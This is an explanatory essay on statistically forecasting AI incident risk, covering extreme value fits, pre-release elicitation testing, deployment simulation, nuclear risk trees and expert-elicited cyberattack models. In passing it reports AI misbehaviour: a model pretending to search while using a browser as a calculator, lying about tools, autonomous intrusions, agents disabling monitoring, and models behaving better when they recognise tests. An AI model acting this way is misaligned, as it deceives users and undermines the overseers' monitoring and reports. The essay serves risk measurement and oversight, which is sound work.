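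Deaths or dollars would be better measures of an incident's size, but there are few comparable figures. For example, fitting one distribution to the losses at Zillow, a property company, and Cruise, a robotaxi company, would assume that the same process produced both. AI companies can collect far more data by testing models before release, and researchers have applied extreme value methods to such tests, but the tests measure failures rather than harm in the world.

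The peaks-over-threshold method has an advantage when records are incomplete, because it needs data only on losses above the threshold. A forecaster could ignore the thousands of minor AI failures that nobody reports. This works only if large incidents reliably become public, and the Yahoo data thefts took years to come to light.

### Borrowing a distribution

When a process has too little data, a forecaster can start with the distribution of a similar one. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, calls this a "lookalike" distribution and describes two ways to use it:

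- Take the distribution of losses or delays from a comparable process without AI, and add a small chance of an extreme failure with a heavy tail. Experts choose both the chance and the heaviness of the tail.
- Assume that the AI system starts with the same distribution as the process it replaces. Refit the distribution as data arrive, and switch to a heavier-tailed one if the fit becomes poor.

Perrier illustrates the idea with an invented delivery business that forecasts demand, picks items in a warehouse and delivers them. Picking takes 10 units of time on average without AI. With AI it usually takes 8, but there is a 2% chance of drawing the time from a heavy-tailed distribution instead. Perrier made similar changes to the other two stages and simulated the total for the whole chain:

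| | No AI | AI in all three stages |
|---|---|---|
| Average total | 13.0 | 11.8 |
| Total exceeded in 5% of runs | 42.8 | 30.6 |
| Average of the worst 5% of runs | 50.5 | 63.1 |

In the first simulation, AI improved the average and even the moderately bad runs, but made the worst ones worse. This follows from Perrier's assumption that the AI stages have heavy tails. In a second simulation, where each stage could move between normal operation, minor failure and major failure, AI made the average worse too, raising the average total from 39.6 to 43.9.

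The borrowed data may have little influence on the estimated size of very rare losses. Suppose four AI losses a year exceed $10 million, and experts assume that 2% of them come from an added tail of losses that starts at $100 million. A loss from this tail would occur once every 12.5 years on average. If the borrowed distribution produces almost no losses that large, the added tail determines the 1-in-100-year loss, which is about $280 million if the tail's shape parameter is 0.5 and $800 million if it is 1. If the experts had chosen 1% instead of 2%, the figures would be $200 million and $400 million.

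Refitting the distribution as new losses occur would correct its estimates of typical losses long before its estimates of extreme ones. By the rule of three, it takes 150 losses without an extreme one to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 2% are extreme. At four losses a year, observing that many would take more than 37 years.

Forecasters could also take the tail shape from a comparable process instead of guessing it, but the estimate depends heavily on which process they choose. In the earlier invented case, with a threshold and scale of $10 million and four exceedances a year, the terrorism shape of 0.71 gives a 1-in-100-year loss of about $1 billion, while the nuclear shape of 1.8 gives about $300 billion. Data breaches have a shape at least as high as nuclear accidents in the 2016 study, but their size is measured in records, and the cost of a breach may not grow in proportion.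 The statistics cannot show which of these processes AI losses most resemble, so forecasters have to justify their choice on other grounds.

### When large incidents have a different cause

Every method so far assumes that large incidents are bigger versions of smaller ones. Reich and Porter question this with an example from weather. In the southern United States, most rain comes from ordinary thunderstorms, but the heaviest rainfall comes mostly from tropical storms. Measuring more thunderstorms would not show how much rain a tropical storm can bring. They ask whether all 853 attacks with more than 10 deaths are comparable to 9/11, which took far more planning than most. White (2013), also commenting on Clauset and Woodard, suggests that different processes may drive different levels of terrorist activity.

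The nuclear record contains some direct evidence that the largest releases come from a different process than smaller ones. Wheatley and colleagues examined 15 radiation releases on a logarithmic scale, where each step means ten times as much radiation. Eleven were below 5 and roughly followed a power law. The other four, from Kyshtym in the Soviet Union, Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, were all between 7 and 8, more than a hundred times larger than any of the eleven. A model with a separate group for the largest releases fitted significantly better than a single power law (p = 0.04). One possible reason is that beyond a certain point operators lose control and one failure sets off others.

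Sornette calls such events "dragon kings", extremes that do not belong to the same distribution as smaller events. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) also concludes that the largest nuclear accidents are dragon kings. The evidence is weaker for financial damage than for radiation. Wheatley and colleagues tested the three costliest accidents and got p-values of around 0.1. They kept a Pareto tail for their loss estimates because there were too few accidents to describe a separate group.

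When the largest incidents have a separate cause, extrapolating from smaller ones can therefore give an estimate that is too low, as with radiation, or too high, as Reich and Porter argued for terrorism. The AI incidents of 2026 suggest how forecasts could be too low, since a record of agents acting alone would not have shown how large a joint attack like the one on Hugging Face could be. Forecasts can also be too low when harms accumulate. One driverless car can hit only so many people, but a faulty update could affect a whole fleet on the same day.

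Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, gives a mathematical version of the objection. In Perrier's model, some property of an AI system, such as its computing resources, varies at random. Losses are zero while the property stays below a critical value, but the system can jump to a harmful state once the property crosses it. A record from below the critical value would therefore contain no information about losses above it. Perrier also argues that those losses would follow a heavy tail, but the proof is inconsistent because one step treats losses as largest just past the critical value and another treats them as largest far past it. The model is also not supported by data, and Perrier does not specify what the critical property would be in a real system.

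The best reason to extrapolate would be a known mechanism that produces incidents of all sizes. The explanation for terrorist plots has a plausible counterpart in AI. Suppose a faulty AI agent does damage that grows exponentially until someone stops it, and that the chance of stopping it is the same every day. If growth and detection are the rates of these two processes, the chance that the final damage exceeds x is:

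P(damage > x) = (x / starting damage)^(−detection / growth)

If the damage from an AI agent grows exponentially until someone stops it, and the chance of stopping it stays constant over time, the final damage follows a power law whose shape parameter is the growth rate divided by the detection rate. If the damage doubles every day and someone has a 50% chance of stopping the agent each day, the shape parameter is 1 and the mean is infinite. If someone has a 50% chance every 12 hours, the shape parameter is 0.5 and the mean is only twice the starting damage. A forecaster could estimate both rates from small incidents, which are far more common than large ones. The formula would fail for incidents large enough that growth speeds up or detection stops working, for example because the agent has disabled its monitoring.

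When causes are known to differ, forecasters can fit the losses from each cause separately and add the rates. This leaves even fewer incidents for each fit, and none for a cause that has not yet produced a large loss. Suppose ordinary AI errors follow the invented case with a shape of zero, so their 1-in-100-year loss is $70 million, while faulty updates shared by thousands of firms cause losses above $1 billion at a rate of 0.02 per year. The true 1-in-100-year loss is then more than $1 billion. But a ten-year record has an 82% chance of containing no loss from such an update, and a forecaster who fitted only the other losses would see nothing wrong with an estimate of $70 million.

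## Predicting failures in use from tests before release

Incident records may take decades to include enough large losses for a forecast, but AI companies can give a model thousands or millions of test queries before release. They can also check their extrapolations by predicting the results of a larger test from a small one.

Even a large test has far fewer queries than actual use. Suppose a model fails once in a million uses, and people use it ten million times. The expected number of failures is 10, and the chance of at least one is 1 − exp(−10), or 99.995%. A test of 1,000 queries has a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. If it finds none, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/1,000 on the failure rate, which would allow 30,000 failures in ten million uses. Wu and Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that a test with too few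 samples almost always finds zero failures, whether the true probability is 1 in 10 billion or 10 billion times smaller.

### Elicitation probabilities

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) extracts more information from each test query. A language model's output is partly random, so a query that usually produces a refusal may occasionally produce a dangerous answer. The paper defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that one answer to it shows a particular unwanted behavior. A query with an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 will almost always pass a test that samples one answer, but it is much more likely to fail than a query with a probability of 1 in a billion.

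The queries with the largest elicitation probabilities often account for most of the risk. Suppose 999,999 queries each have a 1 in a billion chance of eliciting a failure, and one query has a 1 in 100 chance. If the model answers each query once, the last query contributes 0.01 expected failures, and the others together contribute about 0.001.

Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities:

- Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the queries people send.
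- Behavior frequency is the share of queries with an elicitation probability above a chosen threshold, such as 50%.
- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one unwanted answer if the model answers every query once.

Two models can have the same aggregate risk and differ completely on the other measures. Both models in this invented example fail once in a million uses on average, and each receives ten million queries:

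| | Every query has a 1-in-a-million chance of failure | One query in a million always fails |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 0.0001% | Almost certainly 100% |
| Behavior frequency (threshold of 50%) | 0 | 1 in a million |
| Aggregate risk | 99.995% | 99.995% |

Blocking the most dangerous queries would help with the second model but not the first.

### Extending the tail from ten scores

To forecast worst-query risk, Jones and colleagues first convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

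score = −ln(−ln(p))

The score rises with p and has no upper or lower limit. The method assumes that the highest scores follow a straight line:

ln(share of queries above a score) = a × score + b

In extreme value theory, this is a tail with a shape parameter of zero. The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the worst of n queries, they set the share to 1/n, solve for the score and convert it back to a probability.

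Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. On the fitted line, it shrinks by another third with every further tenfold increase in queries:

| Number of queries | Forecast of the highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
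| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

The forecast is sensitive to the few queries with the highest probabilities. If the probability at the 1-in-1,000 level had been 10⁻⁴·⁵, about a third as large, the forecast for 100,000 queries would have been 0.3% instead of 1.7%.

### Checking the method on larger tests

Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries on each of 19 topics involving dangerous chemical or biological substances. They measured how likely several of Anthropic's Claude models were to give a specified harmful answer to each query. They used sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst-query risk in separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000. Their method fits a line to the ten highest scores. For comparison, they also made forecasts with a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores.

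| | Line through the top ten scores | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Share of worst-query forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Typical error, worst-query risk | Factor of 50 | Factor of 250 |
| Typical error, behavior frequency | Factor of 6 to 7 | Factor of 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Typical error, aggregate risk | Factor of 20 | Factor of 300 |

The typical errors are averages on a logarithmic scale. The line's worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of 50, so the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Many of these misses probably involved tiny probabilities, since the average difference between forecast and outcome was under two percentage points. Predicting 1 in a trillion when the truth is 1 in a billion is a thousandfold error, but it would rarely change a decision about a model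 with a few million users.

Increasing the test from 100 to 1,000 queries cut the line's typical worst-query error by a factor of about five. The method also worked for multiple-choice questions about behaviors such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, where its forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal fit.

Most of the tests on dangerous substances used the probability of one exact sentence, which researchers can calculate without sampling any answers. But a real user could get the same information in many wordings, and estimating the chance of any harmful answer usually requires sampling full answers. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show how many samples this can take. They gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. The answer built from the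 model's most likely words was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate failure rates from fewer answers. They alter the model to make harmful answers more likely, sample from the altered version and correct for the change. A harmful answer that the altered version gives 1,000 times as often as the original counts as 1/1,000 of a failure. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. They also found that innocent rewordings could change the probability that a request gets a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so testing a single wording reveals little about the risk from a topic.

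### Queries that the test lacks

Jones and colleagues drew their small and large sets of queries from the same source, and the large sets were at most 1,000 times the size of the small ones. They did not test what happens when real users ask different things, or when attackers adapt their queries to the model.

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the ten-score approach on toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models. In one case, which they chose because the error was large, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

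The forecast error has three parts. The first is noise from having only a few top scores, which tends to make forecasts too high. The second arises if the true tail bends away from the line, which can make the forecast too high or too low. The third arises when the test lacks a rare and dangerous kind of query, which makes the forecast too low. For example, if one query in 10,000 uses an unusually effective trick, a test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of missing it, while a release with 90,000 queries will almost certainly include it.

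This may explain why the method tended to overestimate worst-query risk in the original study and underestimated it on WildChat. Jones and colleagues generated all the queries on a topic from one set of instructions, so those queries probably varied less than real users' prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum also prove that, however small the overall difference between test queries and real ones, the gap between their worst cases can be arbitrarily large once there are enough real queries.

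They propose training the model so that its worst failures follow the line. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. The training needs a safeguard, because a model can also become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. When they trained a model without one, the forecasts improved, but the highest probability of leaking the password rose from 11% to over 50%. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters, so the method has not been tested on the most advanced models.

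The choice of queries also matters when researchers measure a tail directly. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often 12 models produce extremely long answers and, for 10 of them, extremely repetitive ones. The method starts with random prompts, keeps those with the most extreme answers, generates similar prompts and repeats. If each round keeps the top 10%, the prompts left after three rounds represent the top 1 in 1,000. The estimates varied substantially with how the researchers generated the random prompts. Eshra and colleagues therefore treat the estimates as a standard for comparing models and warn against reading them as rates in actual use.

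### Forecasts checked after release

Developers can avoid inventing test queries by reusing real ones. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI does this. The company takes conversations that users had with its previous model, removes the last answer and has the new model write a replacement. Another model checks the new answers for unwanted behavior. The share it flags is the forecast rate of unwanted behavior after release, when OpenAI can run the same check on real conversations.

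OpenAI tested this on GPT-5.4 with 20 types of behavior. The researchers fixed the main forecasts before they looked at the outcomes, although they had updated the method after the model's release. These are some of the results, in flagged answers per 100,000:

| Behavior | Previous model (GPT-5.2) | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
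| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5 across several releases. The largest error among 20 forecasts was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. That forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

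Many rates barely change from one model to the next, so a median error of 1.5 is less impressive than it sounds. Williams and colleagues found that their forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same. An earlier set of forecasts, which they had registered before the release, did not beat that assumption either. The simulation came closer than the no-change assumption in 8 of the 11 cases where a behavior's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but a developer doesn't know in advance which behaviors those will be.

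Changes in what users asked caused less error than flaws in the simulation. Williams and colleagues separated the two by also simulating GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. They estimate that with a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging for routine updates, but they caution that the result does not show how well the method would work for a model that can do something new, since people would use such a model differently.

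Reusing real conversations also makes it harder for a model to recognize that it is being tested and so behave better than usual. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labeled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.1% of the simulated conversations and 5.4% of the real ones.

Agents are harder to simulate because they act on files and websites that keep changing, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI has another model imitate these systems' responses. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Six days after publication, OpenAI added a warning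 that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

The simulation cannot measure behaviors that occur in fewer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million, so the rarest failures still require extrapolation or a deliberate search. No one has yet checked the ten-score method against a release with billions of queries.

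Frequent releases also leave little time to check a forecast before the next model arrives. OpenAI published the system card for GPT-5.6 on July 9, 2026, and the one for GPT-6 Astra eight weeks later. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI could not fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much in the meantime.

All these forecasts are about what a model writes or does, which may not lead to harm. In its system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI expected rates in use to be lower than its estimates, because the estimates left out other safeguards that can stop a bad answer. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the company forecast that 8.6 of every 100,000 answers would violate its harassment policy, or 86,000 in a billion. The number of people harmed would depend on how many of those answers got past the safeguards and what users did with them.

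## Building a rate from scenarios and expert judgement

A harmful answer from an AI model is only one step toward a serious incident. If forecasters can estimate how often the first step happens and how likely each later step is to follow, they can multiply these numbers to get a yearly rate for an incident that has never happened. Nuclear engineers have used this method since the 1970s, and reactors have run long enough to check some of the results.

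### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree starts with a disturbance, such as a nuclear plant losing its outside power supply, and branches wherever a safety system might work or fail. Suppose a plant loses outside power at a rate of 0.05 per year. There is a 1 in 10,000 chance that both backup generators then fail, and a 1 in 10 chance that nobody restores power before the reactor core overheats. The rate of core damage along this branch is:

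0.05 × 0.0001 × 0.1 = 0.0000005 per year

This is one accident every two million years. Engineers add up the rates of all branches that end in core damage to get the plant's total.

A fault tree works backward from a failure to the combinations of causes that could produce it. If each generator has a 1 in 100 chance of not starting and the two fail independently, the chance of losing both is 1 in 10,000, the figure used above. If there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that a flood disables both at once, the chance of losing both rises to about 11 in 10,000, and the rate of core damage is eleven times as high.

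Early estimates of nuclear accident rates relied heavily on the assumption that failures are independent. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, recounts that General Electric in 1966 put the chance of a catastrophic failure at one in a million per year, reasoning that each of three major subsystems would fail only once in 100 years. In 2011, a tsunami knocked out 12 of the Fukushima plant's 13 backup generators at once. If each generator had a 1 in 10 chance of failing in a year, independently of the others, the chance of exactly 12 failing would be about 1 in 100 billion.

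The first comprehensive study of this kind was the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, commissioned by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. One of its useful and surprising findings was that a small pipe break could contribute more to the total risk than the large break that plants were designed to survive. But after a critical review, the Commission said in 1978 that it did not consider the study's figures for overall risk reliable.

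### Predicted and observed reactor accidents

By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had run for 15,247 reactor-years, where one reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year. Raju counted eight reactors that had suffered a significant fuel meltdown: three at Fukushima, one each at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and three in less famous accidents in France and East Germany. The table compares this record with the rates that suppliers and operators have predicted for three newer designs.

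| | Rate of core damage per reactor-year | Accidents expected in 15,247 reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
| VVER (Rosatom) | 1 in 10 million | 0.002 |
| AP1000 (Westinghouse) | 1 in 2 million | 0.008 |
| EPR (Areva) | 1 in 1.4 million | 0.01 |
| Observed worldwide | 1 in 1,900 | 8 |

Raju puts the chance that the true rate is 1 in 10 million or lower at about 4 in a trillion trillion, even if Fukushima counts as a single accident. This calculation assumes a constant rate, and the accidents happened at older reactors. But when Raju allowed for exponential improvement in safety over time and for differences between regions, he still could not reconcile the predictions with the record.

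Reactors already in use make a fairer comparison. Japanese plants that have restarted since Fukushima generally report rates between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, still 50 to 500 times lower than the historical average.

In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), staff at the US regulator, object to this use of the record because plants differ and keep improving. Nuclear experts raise the same objection to extrapolating from past losses. The differences matter a great deal for any single plant but less for a worldwide total, because the rates of different plants add.

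It is harder to rule out that the rate has fallen over time. Commercial reactors ran for roughly another 4,000 reactor-years in the decade after 2012 without core damage. At the old average rate, the chance of that would be about 12%, so it is weak evidence of a decline.

Shared causes and missing scenarios seem more likely to explain the low predictions than bad data on individual parts or disturbances. When the regulator compared component failure rates in risk studies with operating experience, the two generally agreed. Siu and colleagues add that experts' early guesses about how often disturbances occur were too high, which would make the predicted accident rates too high as well.

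### Accident precursors

Accident precursor analysis uses the same trees to learn from near misses. Analysts enter what went wrong at a plant and calculate the chance that the rest of the sequence would have followed. In 2002, for example, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The regulator later estimated that this had carried a roughly 6 in 1,000 chance of core damage.

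Adding up these chances and dividing by exposure gives a rate. Suppose 1,000 reactor-years produce three near misses, with a 1 in 100, a 1 in 500 and a 1 in 2,000 chance of having become an accident:

(0.01 + 0.002 + 0.0005) / 1,000 = 0.0000125 per reactor-year

The estimated rate is one accident in 80,000 reactor-years, even though no accident occurred. Precursor analysis estimates separately how likely each near miss was to become a disaster, whereas Heinrich's accident triangle treats them all as equally likely. Under precursor analysis, a hundred trivial faults therefore do not outweigh one serious near miss like the one at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant.

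These chances can be very uncertain. Devanney, a blogger who considers such numbers meaningless, presents five serious faults for which the regulator and the plant's operator each calculated the added risk. Their figures differed by more than a factor of ten in every case, and by a factor of 800 in one, even though both were supposedly following the same rules. Because a critic chose these five cases, they may not be typical.

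AI companies could measure some of these chances by experiment, as Anthropic did when it reran an intrusion that its research model had started and then stopped. Suppose the model had continued in 70% of reruns, and a continued attack had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 billion in damage. The intrusion would then count as 0.0007 of a serious incident. The 1 in 1,000 would still be a guess, because reruns only measure how often the model continues.

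### SaferAI's model of cyberattacks

The nonprofit SaferAI has adapted these methods to the misuse of AI. Murray, Barrett and colleagues describe the general approach in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). They want AI regulators to be able to set numerical limits like those in aviation, where US rules require failures that would prevent a safe landing to occur less than once per billion flight hours.

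Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply the method to nine types of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each type, they estimate four factors:

yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

The first three factors together give the rate of successful attacks. An attack consists of several steps, such as getting into a network, moving through it and encrypting files. The researchers take these steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of hacking tactics, and estimate the chance that each one succeeds if the previous one did. They assume a single failed step ends the attack, so multiplying these chances gives the overall chance of success.

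The starting point is a baseline in which AI gives attackers no real help. Most of the baseline data come from before criminals widely adopted AI, and the data are missing many attacks.

The next step is to estimate how each factor would change if attackers had a model of a given ability. The researchers define ability by the hardest task a model can complete on one of two benchmarks. Cybench contains 40 hacking puzzles, which they rank by how long the fastest human team took to solve each. BountyBench contains 40 real software vulnerabilities. Neither benchmark tests a model's ability to trick people, which is central to phishing.

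No data connect a benchmark score to, say, the number of ransomware gangs, so this step depends on judgment. Murray and colleagues used a Delphi study, in which experts make estimates separately, discuss them as a group and then revise them. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. For each factor and benchmark task, experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two.

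A single scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, required 50 such sets of numbers from each expert. The researchers therefore had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five different cybersecurity specialists for the other eight scenarios, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

Monte Carlo sampling combines the estimates. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges, multiplies the values and repeats this many times. Taking all the values in each round from one expert preserves the links between that expert's estimates. Someone who expects many attackers may also expect high damage, and mixing values from different experts would hide how far apart the experts' totals are.

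With the best models of October 2025, expected damage was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, and amateur phishing had the largest relative increase. Expected damage rose further with a hypothetical model that could solve all the benchmark tasks. AI models have become much better at hacking since October 2025, so the hypothetical model is probably closer to those available in late 2026.

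The two decreases, in state espionage and in ransomware attacks on large companies, are at least partly an artifact of the simulated experts' ranges, which were often narrower than the baseline's and left out some of the very high values. Suppose the baseline gives a 90% chance that an attack costs $1 million and a 10% chance that it costs $50 million, for an average of $5.9 million. A simulated expert who doubles the usual cost to $2 million but leaves out the $50 million case would lower the average by about two-thirds, to $2 million.

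The human experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. This may be partly because a probability cannot exceed 1, while a quantity has no upper limit. They also disagreed more about quantities as the benchmark tasks became harder. One expert, apparently without noticing, gave a figure for attackers with AI that was only a third of the baseline.

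On the one scenario that both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were as much as 70% lower. These differences multiplied, so the human experts' estimate of the total increase could be more than ten times as large. If the same pattern holds for the other eight scenarios, their results are too low.

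Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They published the numbers so that critics could see which estimates they disagreed with. The model also leaves out how defenders would respond to AI, and it assumes attackers can get around any safeguards on the AI models they use.

### How errors multiply

An invented example shows what multiplying four uncertain numbers does to the result. Suppose AI raises each factor by half:

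| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 200 | 300 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 10 | 15 |
| Chance of success | 2% | 3% |
| Damage per success | $500,000 | $750,000 |
| Successful attacks per year | 40 | 135 |
| Damage per year | $20 million | $101 million |

Four modest increases produce a fivefold rise in damage. Errors multiply in the same way. If all four estimates are too low by a factor of two, the true damage is 16 times the estimate. If the errors are independent, some will be too high and others too low, so they partly cancel. Independent errors of equal size grow with the square root of their number on a logarithmic scale, and the square root of four is two, so the combined error is the error in one factor squared:

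| Error in each factor | Combined error if independent | Combined error if all in the same direction |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | Factor of 4 | Factor of 16 |
| Factor of 3 | Factor of 9 | Factor of 81 |
| Factor of 10 | Factor of 100 | Factor of 10,000 |

The proportional increase in damage is easier to estimate than the level. If the true number of attackers is double the estimate both with and without AI, the damage figures are half what they should be, but the fivefold rise is still correct.

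Expected damage also differs from the rate of serious incidents. If 1 in 10,000 successful attacks costs more than $1 billion, the 135 attacks per year would cause 0.0135 losses of that size per year, or about one every 74 years. If every attack costs exactly $750,000, the expected damage is still $101 million per year, but the rate of billion-dollar losses is zero. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that extreme losses are hard to judge intuitively, and suggest modeling them separately.

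### Scenario writers and underwriters

SaferAI began with types of attack that already exist. Carpenter and colleagues propose "dark speculation" for harms that nobody has thought of yet. They divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. Writing scenarios moves events out of the unimagined group, which makes it possible to estimate their rate and cost.

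The US government already does something similar for terrorism. One of its requests required insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive cesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta on a September morning. The request gave the weight of the explosive and the direction of the wind.

Carpenter and colleagues want to turn this into a regular process for AI. In each round, one team writes a detailed account of a catastrophe, and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how often such an event would occur and how much it would cost. The organizers add the result to a running total, publish it and start another round. The total is a compound Poisson estimate, in which each type of event contributes its rate times its average loss. With invented numbers, it might look like this after two rounds:

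| Event | Rate per year | Average loss | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI incidents of kinds already observed | 2 | $50 million | $100 million |
| Imagined: AI-assisted attack on a power grid | 0.01 | $20 billion | $200 million |
| Imagined: AI trading failure that halts markets | 0.002 | $100 billion | $200 million |
| Total | | | $500 million |

An analyst who used only history would estimate an expected loss of $100 million. Carpenter and colleagues also consider analysts who include some of the imagined risk because of their general awareness. One who included a quarter of it would estimate $200 million. Carpenter and colleagues show that if such analysts improve over time, formal speculation helps most in the early rounds.

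This comparison favors speculation because Carpenter and colleagues measure the history-based analyst's error against their own estimate instead of the truth. They allow for underwriters' mistakes about losses but assume these average out to zero. If the true rates of the two imagined events were a tenth of the underwriters' figures, the true expected loss would be $140 million, and the estimate from history would be much closer to that figure than the one from speculation.

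Carpenter and colleagues keep the two groups apart partly to guard against exaggerated estimates. Underwriters who did not write a frightening scenario are freer to give it a very low rate. That protection fails if the underwriters are as alarmed as the writers, and a single inflated estimate could then push the total past the level at which a regulator would ban a technology. It is also unclear how well underwriters can judge events for which no one has ever filed a claim.

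A scenario as detailed as a bombing on one street corner on one particular morning has almost no chance of happening, so the underwriters must estimate a rate for the whole class of attacks it represents. If two scenarios represent overlapping classes, adding their rates counts the overlap twice.

Publishing the scenarios could also change the risk. It might help governments prepare, but it could give attackers ideas or show a misaligned AI system which actions its overseers are watching for. Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some scenarios private. Their case for the process is theoretical so far, and they say the best test would be to run it and see whether it helps.

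### Scenarios that nobody listed

Summing the rates of listed scenarios leaves out any scenario not on the list. If every listed rate were correct and no scenarios overlapped, the sum would be a lower bound on the true rate. In practice some of the listed rates will be too high, so the sum may exceed the true rate.

Nuclear engineers recognized the problem early. The NRC summary of the 1975 study had a section on how anyone could know that the study covered all accidents. But the study treated fires only briefly, and a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama that same year led engineers to develop detailed fire models. A French study later found that under some conditions a reactor that was shut down or at low power could be about as likely to suffer core damage as one at full power. Siu and colleagues concede that no practical method can guarantee finding every important scenario.

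All nine of SaferAI's scenarios begin with a human attacker who uses AI as a tool, because SaferAI set out to model misuse. The break-in at Hugging Face had no human attacker, so it would not add to the number of attackers or attempts in any scenario. Anyone who treated the nine scenarios as the total risk of AI hacking would have missed the best-known case of 2026.

More rounds of speculation would lengthen the list of scenarios, but Carpenter and colleagues do not model scenarios that nobody has imagined. They warn that people who have worked through many scenarios may become overconfident and underestimate what is missing.

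Incident records can give a rough idea of how incomplete a list of scenarios is. Suppose a record has 50 incidents, and 10 of them are the only ones of their kind. A formula by the mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good puts the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind at 10/50, or 20%. This estimate depends on how finely the forecaster divides incidents into kinds. It also doesn't measure severity, and the greater worry is that the new kinds will be the most severe.

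### Rates from historical catastrophes

Forecasters can avoid listing scenarios by counting past catastrophes from every cause. Since 1500, about 11 events, all of them wars, famines or epidemics, have each killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, a rate of about 0.02 per year. The rate for events that kill at least 10% is about 0.002 per year, so the chance of at least one in the next 25 years is about 5%.

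The tenfold drop in rate for a tenfold increase in deaths corresponds to a tail with a shape parameter of 1. Extending this pattern to smaller disasters would imply a rate of 0.2 per year for events that kill at least 0.1% of the population, but the recorded rate is only about 0.08. Historians may have missed many of the smaller disasters, or a different curve may fit better.

A base rate like this includes causes that nobody foresaw, but the forecaster has to choose which past events to count. If the forecaster counts accidents with new technologies, the record contains none that killed 1% of humanity. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 3/525, or about 0.006 per year, which still allows a 13% chance of such an accident in 25 years.

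The choice of exposure unit, such as years or doublings of the world economy, also matters. The economy has doubled about as many times since 1900 as in the previous 1,900 years. If catastrophes occurred at a constant rate per doubling, they would now be far more frequent per year than before. The period since about 1960 has been unusually calm, which does not support this, but a few quiet decades are weak evidence about events that occur twice a century.

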